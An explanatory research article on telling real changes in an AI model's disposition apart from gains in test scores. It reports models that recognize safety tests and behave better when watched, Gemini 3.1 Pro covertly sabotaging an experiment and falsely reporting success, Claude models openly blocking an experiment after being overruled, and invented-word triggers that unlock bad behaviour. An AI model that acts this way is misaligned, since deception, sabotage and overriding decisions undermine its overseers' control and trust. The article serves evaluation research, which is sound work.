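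The spec dealt with self-preservation, the motive the test provokes, so the low rates are better evidence about that motive than about harmful behaviour in general.

The researchers then tested whether reasons work better than rules. They expanded five rules to the same total length in two ways, either by explaining the values behind each rule or by adding detailed subrules. Both versions led to better behaviour than the bare rules. Explanations were more effective than subrules against one error, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5, this error fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules. In Qwen3, it fell from 6% to 0% with explanations and to 2% with subrules. The advantage of explanations was smaller than the advantage of including ethical reasoning in answers in *Teaching Claude Why*.

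The support company's spec might explain that refunds are limited so that customers who complain loudly don't get better treatment than quieter ones. An assistant that has learned this reason could apply it to a request for free delivery, which the refund policy doesn't mention.

### Changing the scenarios in pretraining

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in the text about AI in their pretraining data. To test the models, they wrote 4,174 questions in which an AI chooses between an acceptable action and one that would help it gain power, deceive people or avoid shutdown.

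For 2,671 of these questions, the researchers generated an average of about 2,800 documents per question. The documents described an AI that faced a similar situation, chose the acceptable action and explained why it had rejected the other. They made up about 1% of the training text. The remaining 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

| Pretraining data | Harmful choices, questions with matching documents | Harmful choices, other questions |
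|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |

The positive documents improved results by 36 points on the first group of questions and 34 on the second, a transfer ratio of about 0.94, so they taught more than the answers to particular questions. But both groups had the same two-option format and covered the same kinds of danger, so we can't tell from the ratio how far the improvement would extend to a model working as an agent. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too weak to test on long tasks with tools.

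Much of the difference remained after post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model chose the harmful option on 34% of the first group of questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. The rate for the model trained on documents about misbehaving AI throughout pretraining fell to 21%, below the ordinary model's. The rate for a model trained on such documents only towards the end of pretraining stayed above 40%. A base model's score therefore did not always predict its behaviour after further training, or even the direction of the effect.

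Tice and colleagues also gave their models TRAIT, the scenario test of the Big Five and the Dark Triad. Before post-training, the positive documents had lowered scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy but had hardly changed the Big Five. Post-training then removed most of the personality differences between the models. The finished models would have looked much alike to a developer who used only TRAIT, but one still chose the harmful option more than three times as often as the other on questions about power and deception. TRAIT's situations are closer to everyday life, such as whether to ruin a competitor's business in revenge, and may not test the tendency that the documents changed.

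Fiction was much less effective here than in Anthropic's experiments. The researchers tried classic novels rewritten to include a loyal AI companion, and a separate set of stories about a virtuous character. Both were much less effective than the documents that matched the test scenarios. The researchers suggest this may be mainly because those documents resembled the test questions. Other possible reasons are that stories spend many words on plot and scenery, or that small models cannot apply a lesson from a story about a river journey to a decision about shutdown. Anthropic's stories focused more on the AI's decisions, and its models were more capable, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. It is still unclear how much the success of synthetic documents depends on choosing subjects close to the test.

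### When a model recognizes the test

A honeypot score can also improve because the model becomes better at noticing honeypots. Suppose a model treats a fraction q of the test runs as tests. If it takes the harmful option at rate a in those runs and at rate b in the others, then

measured rate = qa + (1 − q)b

Suppose a is 0% and b is 22%. If q is 0.1, the measured rate is 19.8%. If training raises q to 0.9, the measured rate falls to 2.2%, with a and b unchanged. In real work, where the model rarely suspects a test, it would still take the harmful option about 22% of the time. This might happen because signs of a test remind the model of its ethical principles, which requires no intent to deceive.

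Training on near-copies of a test could plausibly raise q, because they share its improbable details, such as a convenient secret and a deadline for the model's replacement. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a possible example. Sonnet 4.5 took deceptive actions in two of about 52,000 runs of the blackmail test and related scenarios. It was also much more likely than earlier models to consider that it might be in a test. Anthropic suspects this tendency is related to the model's expanded safety training, which covered behaviour similar to some of the tests.

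Anthropic altered the model's internal activity to estimate how much recognition mattered. The researchers looked for directions in that activity that correspond to ideas such as fiction or testing. For instance, they found one by comparing the model's activity on a sentence about an AI being tested with its activity on a sentence about an AI talking to a user. They then pushed the activity opposite to these directions while the model worked through the honeypots.

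| Test | Runs in which Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Its harmful actions | With recognition suppressed | Sonnet 4's harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Pushing along random directions with the same strength produced no harmful actions on the synthetic honeypots, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the increase. The most effective direction restored most of the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor on those honeypots, but only a small part of it on research sabotage.

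These figures could overestimate the effect of recognition, because the researchers tried 14 directions and the highest rates come from the most effective ones. The intervention may also have impaired the model's reasoning about ethics. The figures could also be too low, since the intervention may have suppressed recognition only partly. Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognizing tests, but that it also improved in ways that don't depend on this. Alexa Pan puts more weight on the role of recognition, arguing that it seems to make the model appear meaningfully better behaved in these tests.

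Anthropic did not publish full results from the suite for Haiku 4.5, the other model trained on the near-copies. In a passage of the model's system card quoted by Simon Willison, the company explains that the model often said it was in a test. Because the suite consisted of many variants of three core scenarios, Anthropic expected the model to recognize the other variants as tests too, and did not trust the results to show how it would behave in real situations of that kind.

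A model can learn to think about tests without training on near-copies of them. In its 2026 report *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI examined its o3 model during reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training. The model reasoned that it might be in a safety test in 2% of safety-test runs at first and in 20.6% later, although the training contained no safety tests. OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about grading or oversight outside the story of a task, such as whether hidden checks will run after the model submits its code. Metagaming became more common, but in many of the safety tests the model took misaligned actions about as often as before, or more often. A model that is aware of grading doesn't automatically score better, since it can guess wrongly about what earns a reward.

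The habit matters for safety training because a model could pass by working out what the grader wants, without learning to care about the user or the rules. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, the model records measurements that exceed a limit, and it can falsify the log. Between the end of capabilities training and release, the model's rate of misaligned actions in this scenario fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and its visible metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the model learned to act well for the intended reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about grading. In another scenario, an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

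Similar doubts apply to training against scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. According to a summary of the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, such training reduced scheming about 30-fold in two OpenAI models, but the models also became more aware of their situation. Excluding runs in which a model mentions a test would not solve the problem. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* points out that if a model mentions the test in 20% of runs, it may have silently recognized it in some of the other 80%.

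### Newer models in unfamiliar scenarios

Researchers can also find out what training has changed by inventing situations that developers have not yet trained against. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) did this after Anthropic had reported its progress on blackmail. In one scenario, a model working as a research agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to withdraw consent, and the project leader has overruled the objection. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models.

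Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one, it replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported that the run completed successfully. It was also the model that most often said it might be in a test, but it covertly sabotaged the experiment about as often in the runs where it said this (7 of 12) as in the others (4 of 8).

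Anthropic had trained all five Claude models tested with its newer methods, and none of them interfered covertly. Several interfered openly, blocking or changing the experiment without permission and telling the team. Opus 4.5 did this in 8 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13 and Opus 4.7 in 2.

A model that has learned to reason about ethics might be more inclined to act on its own moral judgement against instructions. Training on reasons would then also have strengthened a disposition that a blackmail test does not measure. The results don't establish this, because models from other developers intervened openly at similar rates, including Kimi K2.6 in 10 runs and DeepSeek V4 in 8. Lynch and colleagues also warn against ranking models by these figures, since they refined the scenario mainly using Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A more direct test would compare Sonnet 4's behavior in this scenario before and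 after training on the advice data. A support company that teaches its assistant why honesty matters could similarly check whether, after this training, the assistant starts contacting customers on its own when it disagrees with a manager's decision.

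## Tests for whether a score gain reflects a changed disposition

After training raises a model's trait score, a developer can look for what changed in four places: measures not used in training, the pattern of changes across the test's items, settings unlike the training examples, and the model's internal activity. A gain can pass any one of these tests even if the disposition hasn't changed, so a developer needs several.

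### Held-out measures and the transfer ratio

Education researchers developed the first kind of test when US states began to reward and punish schools for their results. In Texas in the 1990s, students had to pass the state's test to finish high school, and the scores affected how officials evaluated teachers and principals. Scores rose so quickly that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the gains with results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test that carried no rewards or penalties. Researchers sometimes call this use of an outside test "audit testing". RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* had earlier examined whether large gains on Kentucky's state test reflected real learning.

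Between 1994 and 1998, the reading scores of Texas fourth graders rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the group of students, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP, a national test. White students had the smallest gain on the state test, 0.31, and their NAEP gain of 0.13 was 42% as large. Part of that NAEP gain reflected a nationwide rise in reading scores, since white students in Texas gained only 0.08 more than white students nationally.

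Texas published its questions after each test, and the next year's were very similar. Klein and colleagues think it plausible that schools spent much of their time preparing students for those kinds of question, but they did not establish the cause.

0.42 is a transfer ratio, and a model developer can calculate one in the same way. Suppose that agreeableness scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across comparable untrained models. The support company's gain from 60 to 85 is 2.5 standard deviations. The company also asks people to rate the assistant's patience in billing disputes left out of training. The average rating rises from 4.2 to 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5 across the same untrained models, so this is a gain of 0.8 standard deviations.

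transfer ratio = 0.8 / 2.5 = 0.32

The company should also report how uncertain the ratio is. If the gain in patience has a standard error of 0.2 standard deviations, a 95% interval for that gain runs from about 0.4 to 1.2, and the ratio could be from 0.16 to 0.48.

The ratio can be low even when the score gain reflects a changed disposition. One possible reason is chance variation in the patience ratings. If chance accounts for 36% of their variance, the standard deviation of true patience is 0.5 × √0.64 = 0.4, rather than 0.5. The gain in patience is then 1.0 standard deviation and the ratio is 0.40, provided that chance has little effect on the agreeableness score. The ratio may also be low because the two measures cover different things. Klein and colleagues accept that a gap between the state test and NAEP does not prove that NAEP is right.

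A ceiling on the trained test instead makes the gain on that test look smaller and the transfer ratio look higher. Some Texas students answered nearly every question correctly, so their scores could hardly rise further.

Klein and colleagues also tested about 2,000 fifth graders at 20 Texas schools. Students' scores on the state mathematics test correlated at 0.46 with their scores on another mathematics test, but the correlation between school averages was 0.02. Averages usually correlate more strongly than individual scores. The researchers are reluctant to generalize from 20 schools, but this is the pattern we would expect if schools differed in how much they drilled students for the state test. Similarly, a developer who validates a score on many conversations with one model could be wrong to use it to compare models from different training runs.

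### Choosing the second measure

The second measure is useful only if its errors are independent of the first measure's errors. In the earlier equation S = D + R + e, a response style R could raise the score without changing the disposition D. Let the second measure be

H = D + kR + e′

where k is the effect of the same response style on H, and e′ is chance. If 3 points of a 10-point gain come from D and 7 from R, the gain on H is 3 + 7k.

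| Effect of response style on the second measure (k) | Gain on the second measure | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 1.00 |

The disposition changes by 3 points in every row, but only the measure in the first row shows this change correctly, because response style does not affect it. A second questionnaire would often be closer to the measure in the last row.

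Training can make two judge models' errors rise together even if those errors are unrelated among untrained models, so checking untrained models isn't enough. Suppose untrained models rarely begin a reply with "I completely understand how you feel", but the company's training makes the assistant start every reply that way. Two judge models that reward the phrase will both score the assistant as more patient. The company would get a more independent measure by having people record whether the assistant answered a repeated question without cutting the customer off.

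A held-out measure also stops being held out once the developer uses it to make choices. Suppose the company trains 20 versions of its assistant, each with a true gain of 0.8 standard deviations in patience, and each version's rating has a chance error of 0.2. The highest of 20 such errors averages about 1.87 × 0.2, or 0.37. If the company picks the version with the best patience rating, the measured gain will average about 1.17, giving a transfer ratio of 0.47 when the true figure is 0.32.

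Fresh conversations and new raters would remove this error, but they wouldn't remove the effect of a response style that the rating method rewards. The company therefore needs one outside measure for choosing between versions and a second that it doesn't use until it has chosen. Anthropic's broader alignment assessment served as an outside check when its researchers compared datasets by honeypot scores.

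A high transfer ratio on a well-chosen measure is good evidence that training changed more than the model's answers to the test, but that evidence applies only to the conduct the company measured.

### The pattern across items

A developer can also learn something from the trained test itself by looking at which answers changed. In the reflective model, where one hidden trait causes all the answers,

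Xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

where Xᵢ is the answer to item i, η is the hidden trait and εᵢ is everything else that affects the answer. The loading λᵢ measures how strongly the item reflects the trait. Researchers estimate loadings from the correlations between items.

If training changes the answers only by changing the hidden trait η, each item should shift in proportion to its loading. An increase of 1 in η raises an item with a loading of 0.8 by 0.8 and an item with a loading of 0.4 by 0.4. In *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor*, VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020) proved that every item must have the same ratio of shift to loading if the hidden trait is the only link between the items and the variable being studied, such as a treatment. They used this result to build a statistical test.

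The table applies this to two imaginary training runs, with shifts in standard deviations.

| Loading | Shift in run A | Shift ÷ loading | Shift in run B | Shift ÷ loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Run A is consistent with a change in a single trait, but run B isn't, because a change large enough to move the first item by 0.8 should also have moved the others by 0.6 and 0.4. The average answer still rises by 0.3 in run B, so a developer who looked only at the total would record a gain. Training on examples that closely resemble the first item could produce the pattern in run B.

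Reverse-keyed items make the test stricter. The score on an item such as "I lose patience with people", with a loading of −0.5, should fall by 0.5 when the trait rises by 1. If it rises with the others, the model may just have learned to agree with any statement.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied their test to a well-known five-item questionnaire on life satisfaction. The questionnaire does well on the usual measures of consistency, and people with higher scores were less likely to die over the next four years. Strong agreement with each of four items was associated with a 15–28% lower risk of death. For the fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", the difference was 2% and not statistically significant. With data from 12,135 people, the test gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹, so a single trait of life satisfaction could not account for the pattern.

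Internal consistency does not rule out this problem, because items can correlate well with one another in an untrained population and still respond separately to a treatment.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt also offer a version that doesn't need estimated loadings, which can be wrong if the items share other influences. It requires at least three groups, which could be the original model, a copy saved halfway through training, and the final model. The developer then checks whether the items' shifts stay in the same proportions as training continues. This version is easier to pass. If the three items in run B had shifted by 0.4, 0.05 and 0 at the halfway point, run B would pass because the proportions stayed the same, even though they don't match the loadings.

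Passing even the stricter version doesn't confirm that the trait changed. The hidden factor is whatever makes untrained models' answers vary together, which may not be the trait the questionnaire is named after. Meyer and colleagues, for example, attributed most of the variation between models to response bias. Loadings from such data could mostly reflect how strongly each item attracts a biased answer. Training that increased the bias would then shift the items in the expected proportions. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt regard repeated passes, across many different treatments and outcomes, as evidence for a single underlying cause but not proof.

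A model can fail the test even when training has changed its behavior in a useful way. Training might make an assistant more compassionate without making it more compliant, so scores would rise unevenly across the items. A model can also fail because an item had little room to rise, for example if it already averaged 4.8 out of 5. The developer should check which items' scores changed before deciding what a failure means.

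The method also assumes independent respondents. Treating a thousand answers from one model under slightly different prompts as if they came from a thousand people would make the result look far more certain than it is.

Education researchers have used item patterns for the same purpose. Koretz and McCaffrey (2005) explored whether differential item functioning could distinguish real gains from inflated ones. An item functions differentially when it is easier or harder for one group than for another of equal overall ability. They compared how these patterns changed between 1990 and 2000 in five states with large gains in eighth-grade mathematics and five with small gains.

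### Changed contexts

A disposition should appear in more than one setting, so another test is whether the gain persists when the setting changes. Earlier experiments changed the setting by prompting a trained model to adopt the opposite trait. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to confine bad behaviour to a single context and found that a less obvious change can matter just as much.

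Researchers wanted a model to learn useful things from flawed training data without picking up the flaws. They added an invented word to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter base model. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, they gave the word a meaning by training the model on documents in which AI systems behave badly in a special mode named by the word and behave normally otherwise. After general training as an assistant, the model was trained on 18,447 conversations in which an assistant gives dangerous medical, financial or sports advice, all with the invented word in the system prompt.

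The researchers then tested the model on TRAIT. It scored low on all three Dark Triad traits with an ordinary prompt, but near the top of the scale when the prompt included the invented word. Adding the word also lowered its scores for agreeableness and conscientiousness and raised those for extraversion and neuroticism, while openness hardly changed. The weights were the same throughout, so a developer who tested the model only with an ordinary prompt would have missed most of what it had learned in training.

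The bad behaviour could also be brought out without the invented word. The researchers tried prompts that left the word out and told the model it was in "quarantine", "sandbox" or "simulation" mode.

| System prompt | Risky advice | Other misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 21% | 17% |
| Sandbox mode | 38% | 27% |
| Simulation mode | 43% | 33% |
| Quarantine mode | 51% | 37% |

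Before the training on dangerous advice, the model gave risky advice in 0% to 2% of answers under all four prompts. After the training, it scored low on the Dark Triad under the ordinary prompt but still gave risky advice in about a fifth of answers.

Other things the model learned from the same conversations depended much less on context. In some versions of the training data, the assistant gave its bad advice in German or in Shakespearean English. The trained models kept using these styles with an ordinary prompt, and adding the invented word made the styles only slightly more common. One training run can therefore produce some changes that carry over to new settings and others that mostly do not, so a developer has to test each property separately.

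A cue can also become a trigger unintentionally. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues rewarded models both for dangerous advice and for following formatting instructions. Later, adding formatting instructions to unrelated questions made misaligned answers more common, even with no mention of the special mode. The support company could run into a harmless version of this problem if every patient reply in its training data came from a conversation with a ticket number at the top. The assistant might then be less patient when the number was missing.

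These models were deliberately trained to behave badly, and the method worked less consistently at two other model sizes, so the figures don't show how often ordinary trait training produces behaviour that depends on context. They do show that changing a single word in the prompt can move a trait score from one end of the scale to the other.

Even ordinary rewording of a prompt can change what a developer would conclude. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how training changes a model's response to details about a character, such as a high or low tolerance for risk. For each detail and kind of task, they estimated a multiplier, where 2 means that the detail shifts the model's answers twice as much after training as before. When they reworded the prompts, multipliers estimated from the new wording predicted answers better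 than the old ones in all six pairs of models they tested, even after they rescaled the old ones to account for an overall change in strength. Changing only the prompt's examples, or the country it mentioned, often reduced the old multipliers' accuracy less.

The old and new multipliers had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, but these fell to between 0.15 and 0.63 once Zhou and colleagues subtracted the average multiplier. Most of the apparent agreement came from the overall effect of training, and much less from the particular details it affected. A developer who sees every trait score rise under two different prompts could similarly mistake one general effect for the same set of specific changes.

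The support company could test the assistant without the system prompt used in training, with access to customers' accounts, and in a dispute that runs for thirty messages. If patience improves in all three contexts, a narrow habit becomes a less likely explanation. The company can't test every context, though, and no outside tester of the model in O'Brien and colleagues' study would have thought to try the invented word.

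### Steering a trait from inside

All these tests rely on what a model writes or chooses. A developer with access to the weights can also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) looked for parts of the activations that affect both trait scores and social behaviour.

One study used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each Big Five trait, it collected 500 pairs of short descriptions in which someone high in the trait and someone low in it react to the same situation. It kept the features that were active much more often for one kind of reaction than for the other. These differences remained when the descriptions were reworded. The study then added each feature's direction to the activations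 while the model answered questions, a technique called steering, and chose one feature per trait that changed the answers as expected.

The table gives the percentage of valid TRAIT answers that favoured the high-trait option in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the one model they tested.

| Trait | Steered down | Not steered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 62.8 | 70.5 | 78.5 |
| Conscientiousness | 82.9 | 87.0 | 90.4 |
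| Extraversion | 39.7 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| Neuroticism | 10.2 | 21.2 | 44.1 |
| Openness | 51.6 | 52.1 | 54.4 |

All the scores moved in the intended direction, although openness barely moved. At least 94% of the answers were still valid. Checking validity is important because an older steering method raised the neuroticism score to 92.9, but only 14% of its answers were coherent enough to count.

Zhang and colleagues then steered the same features while the model worked through SocialEval, a benchmark of interpersonal abilities. Steering agreeableness up rather than down improved results on managing anger and on ethical competence, but reduced performance on several tasks that involve asserting oneself or getting things done. Higher extraversion improved expressive skills and made the model worse at managing details. The researchers point out that these trade-offs match findings about people.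 Some matches would probably occur by chance, because the benchmark covers many abilities and the literature on personality is large, but the experiment links trait answers to performance on a different kind of task.

Steering one feature changed both the score and the model's behavior on the social tasks, so the feature is a cause of both changes, at least when researchers steer it. A training run that raises the score may do so by changing this feature, or it may raise the score without changing behavior on the social tasks.

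To find out by which route training raised the score, the company would have to compare the model's activations before and after training. Suppose steering its assistant's agreeableness feature by one unit raises the score by 8 points, as in Zhang and colleagues' model. If training moved the average activity along that feature by half a unit, this shift would account for about 4 of the 25 points gained, assuming the effect is proportional to the size of the shift. The company could then subtract half a unit along that feature while the trained model talks to customers. If the model's patience fell back to its original level, training had probably improved patience through that feature. As a control, the company could steer by the same amount in random directions, as Anthropic did in its experiments on test recognition.

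### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

Persona vectors are a simpler way to measure such a shift. Researchers take a model's average activations when it is prompted to express a trait and subtract its average activations when it is prompted to avoid that trait. According to earlier work summarized in *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning and other later training can push a model along these vectors, often in unexpected ways.

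Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, turned persona vectors into a trait score. A judge model first rates the answers that the model gives when told to express the trait and when told to avoid it. The researchers then calculate how far along the persona vector the model lies when it has neither instruction:

score = low + c × (high − low)

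Here c is 0 if the model's activity matches the trait-avoiding case and 1 if it matches the trait-expressing case. If the trait-avoiding answers are scored 20, the trait-expressing answers are scored 90, and c is 0.6, the trait score is 20 + 0.6 × (90 − 20) = 62.

Ma and colleagues report that these scores are considerably more stable than questionnaire scores when the wording or the assigned role changes. That reduces one source of error, but a stable score can still measure the wrong thing. A prompt to be agreeable probably makes a model both more considerate and more flattering, so the persona vector would combine the two. Training that increased only the flattery would then raise both this score and the questionnaire score, so their errors would not be independent.

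Lu and colleagues found a broader direction in activation space that could affect many trait scores at once. They had three open-weight models answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost. The resulting activations differed mainly in how closely the character resembled the model's usual assistant. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the assistant's average activation minus the average across the characters. Steering models away from the assistant end made them more willing to identify as someone else.

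When Lu and colleagues repeated the procedure with traits, the assistant end of the main dimension included traits such as conscientious, methodical and calm, and the other end included flippant and bitter. Training that only moved a model further towards its usual assistant character might therefore raise several desirable trait scores together. The support company could check for this by measuring movement along the Assistant Axis as well as along a persona vector for agreeableness.

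The axis also helps to explain why some gains might disappear in long conversations. The models stayed close to their usual character during coding and other well-defined tasks, but drifted from it when users made emotional disclosures or asked about the model's own workings. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activity within a normal range on the axis reduced this behaviour. Lu and colleagues conclude that training only loosely ties a model to its assistant character. An assistant that is patient in short exchanges may therefore be least reliable with the upset customers the company wanted it to be patient with.

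### A worked protocol

Suppose the support company has just raised its assistant's agreeableness score from 60 to 85. It could proceed as follows:

1. Keep the original model unchanged, and train a control copy for the same length of time on friendly replies that don't involve patience. As in the experiments that separated a belief from a general mood, the control shows how much of the gain comes from friendliness alone.
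2. Before looking at any results, write down what should change and what shouldn't. Here, patience should improve and improper refunds should not increase.
3. Compare the shifts in individual test items with their loadings, and repeat the test with the options in reverse order.
4. Give all three models the same 200 unused billing disputes, and have people rate the replies without knowing which model wrote them.
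5. Repeat the disputes in a changed context, such as with access to customers' accounts.
6. If the weights are accessible, measure how far training moved the model along an agreeableness direction, then reverse that movement and rate its patience again.

The first five steps might produce these results:

| Measure | Original | Friendly control | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness score | 60 | 72 | 85 |
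| Patience in chat (1–7) | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Patience with account access (1–7) | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Improper refunds in 200 disputes | 8 | 10 | 22 |

Nearly half of the 25-point gain also appears in the control, so the company should not credit that part to training in patience. The trained model scores 13 points (1.3 standard deviations) above the control, and its patience in chat is 0.3 points (0.6 standard deviations) higher. The transfer ratio is therefore 0.6/1.3, or 0.46, for the part of the gain that friendliness does not explain, compared with 0.32 for the whole gain.

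When the assistant has account access, patience improves by only 0.1 over both the original and the control, so most of the improvement depends on the chat setting. If the item shifts also fit the items' loadings, that would be compatible with a more agreeable disposition, but it would not outweigh the refunds, which nearly tripled. The training has probably made the assistant more willing to give in.

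The company should not let this version handle refunds. It could add examples in which the assistant patiently refuses an improper request, including some where it has account access, and train again from the original model. Because the 200 disputes have influenced the company's decisions, it will need new disputes to judge the next version.
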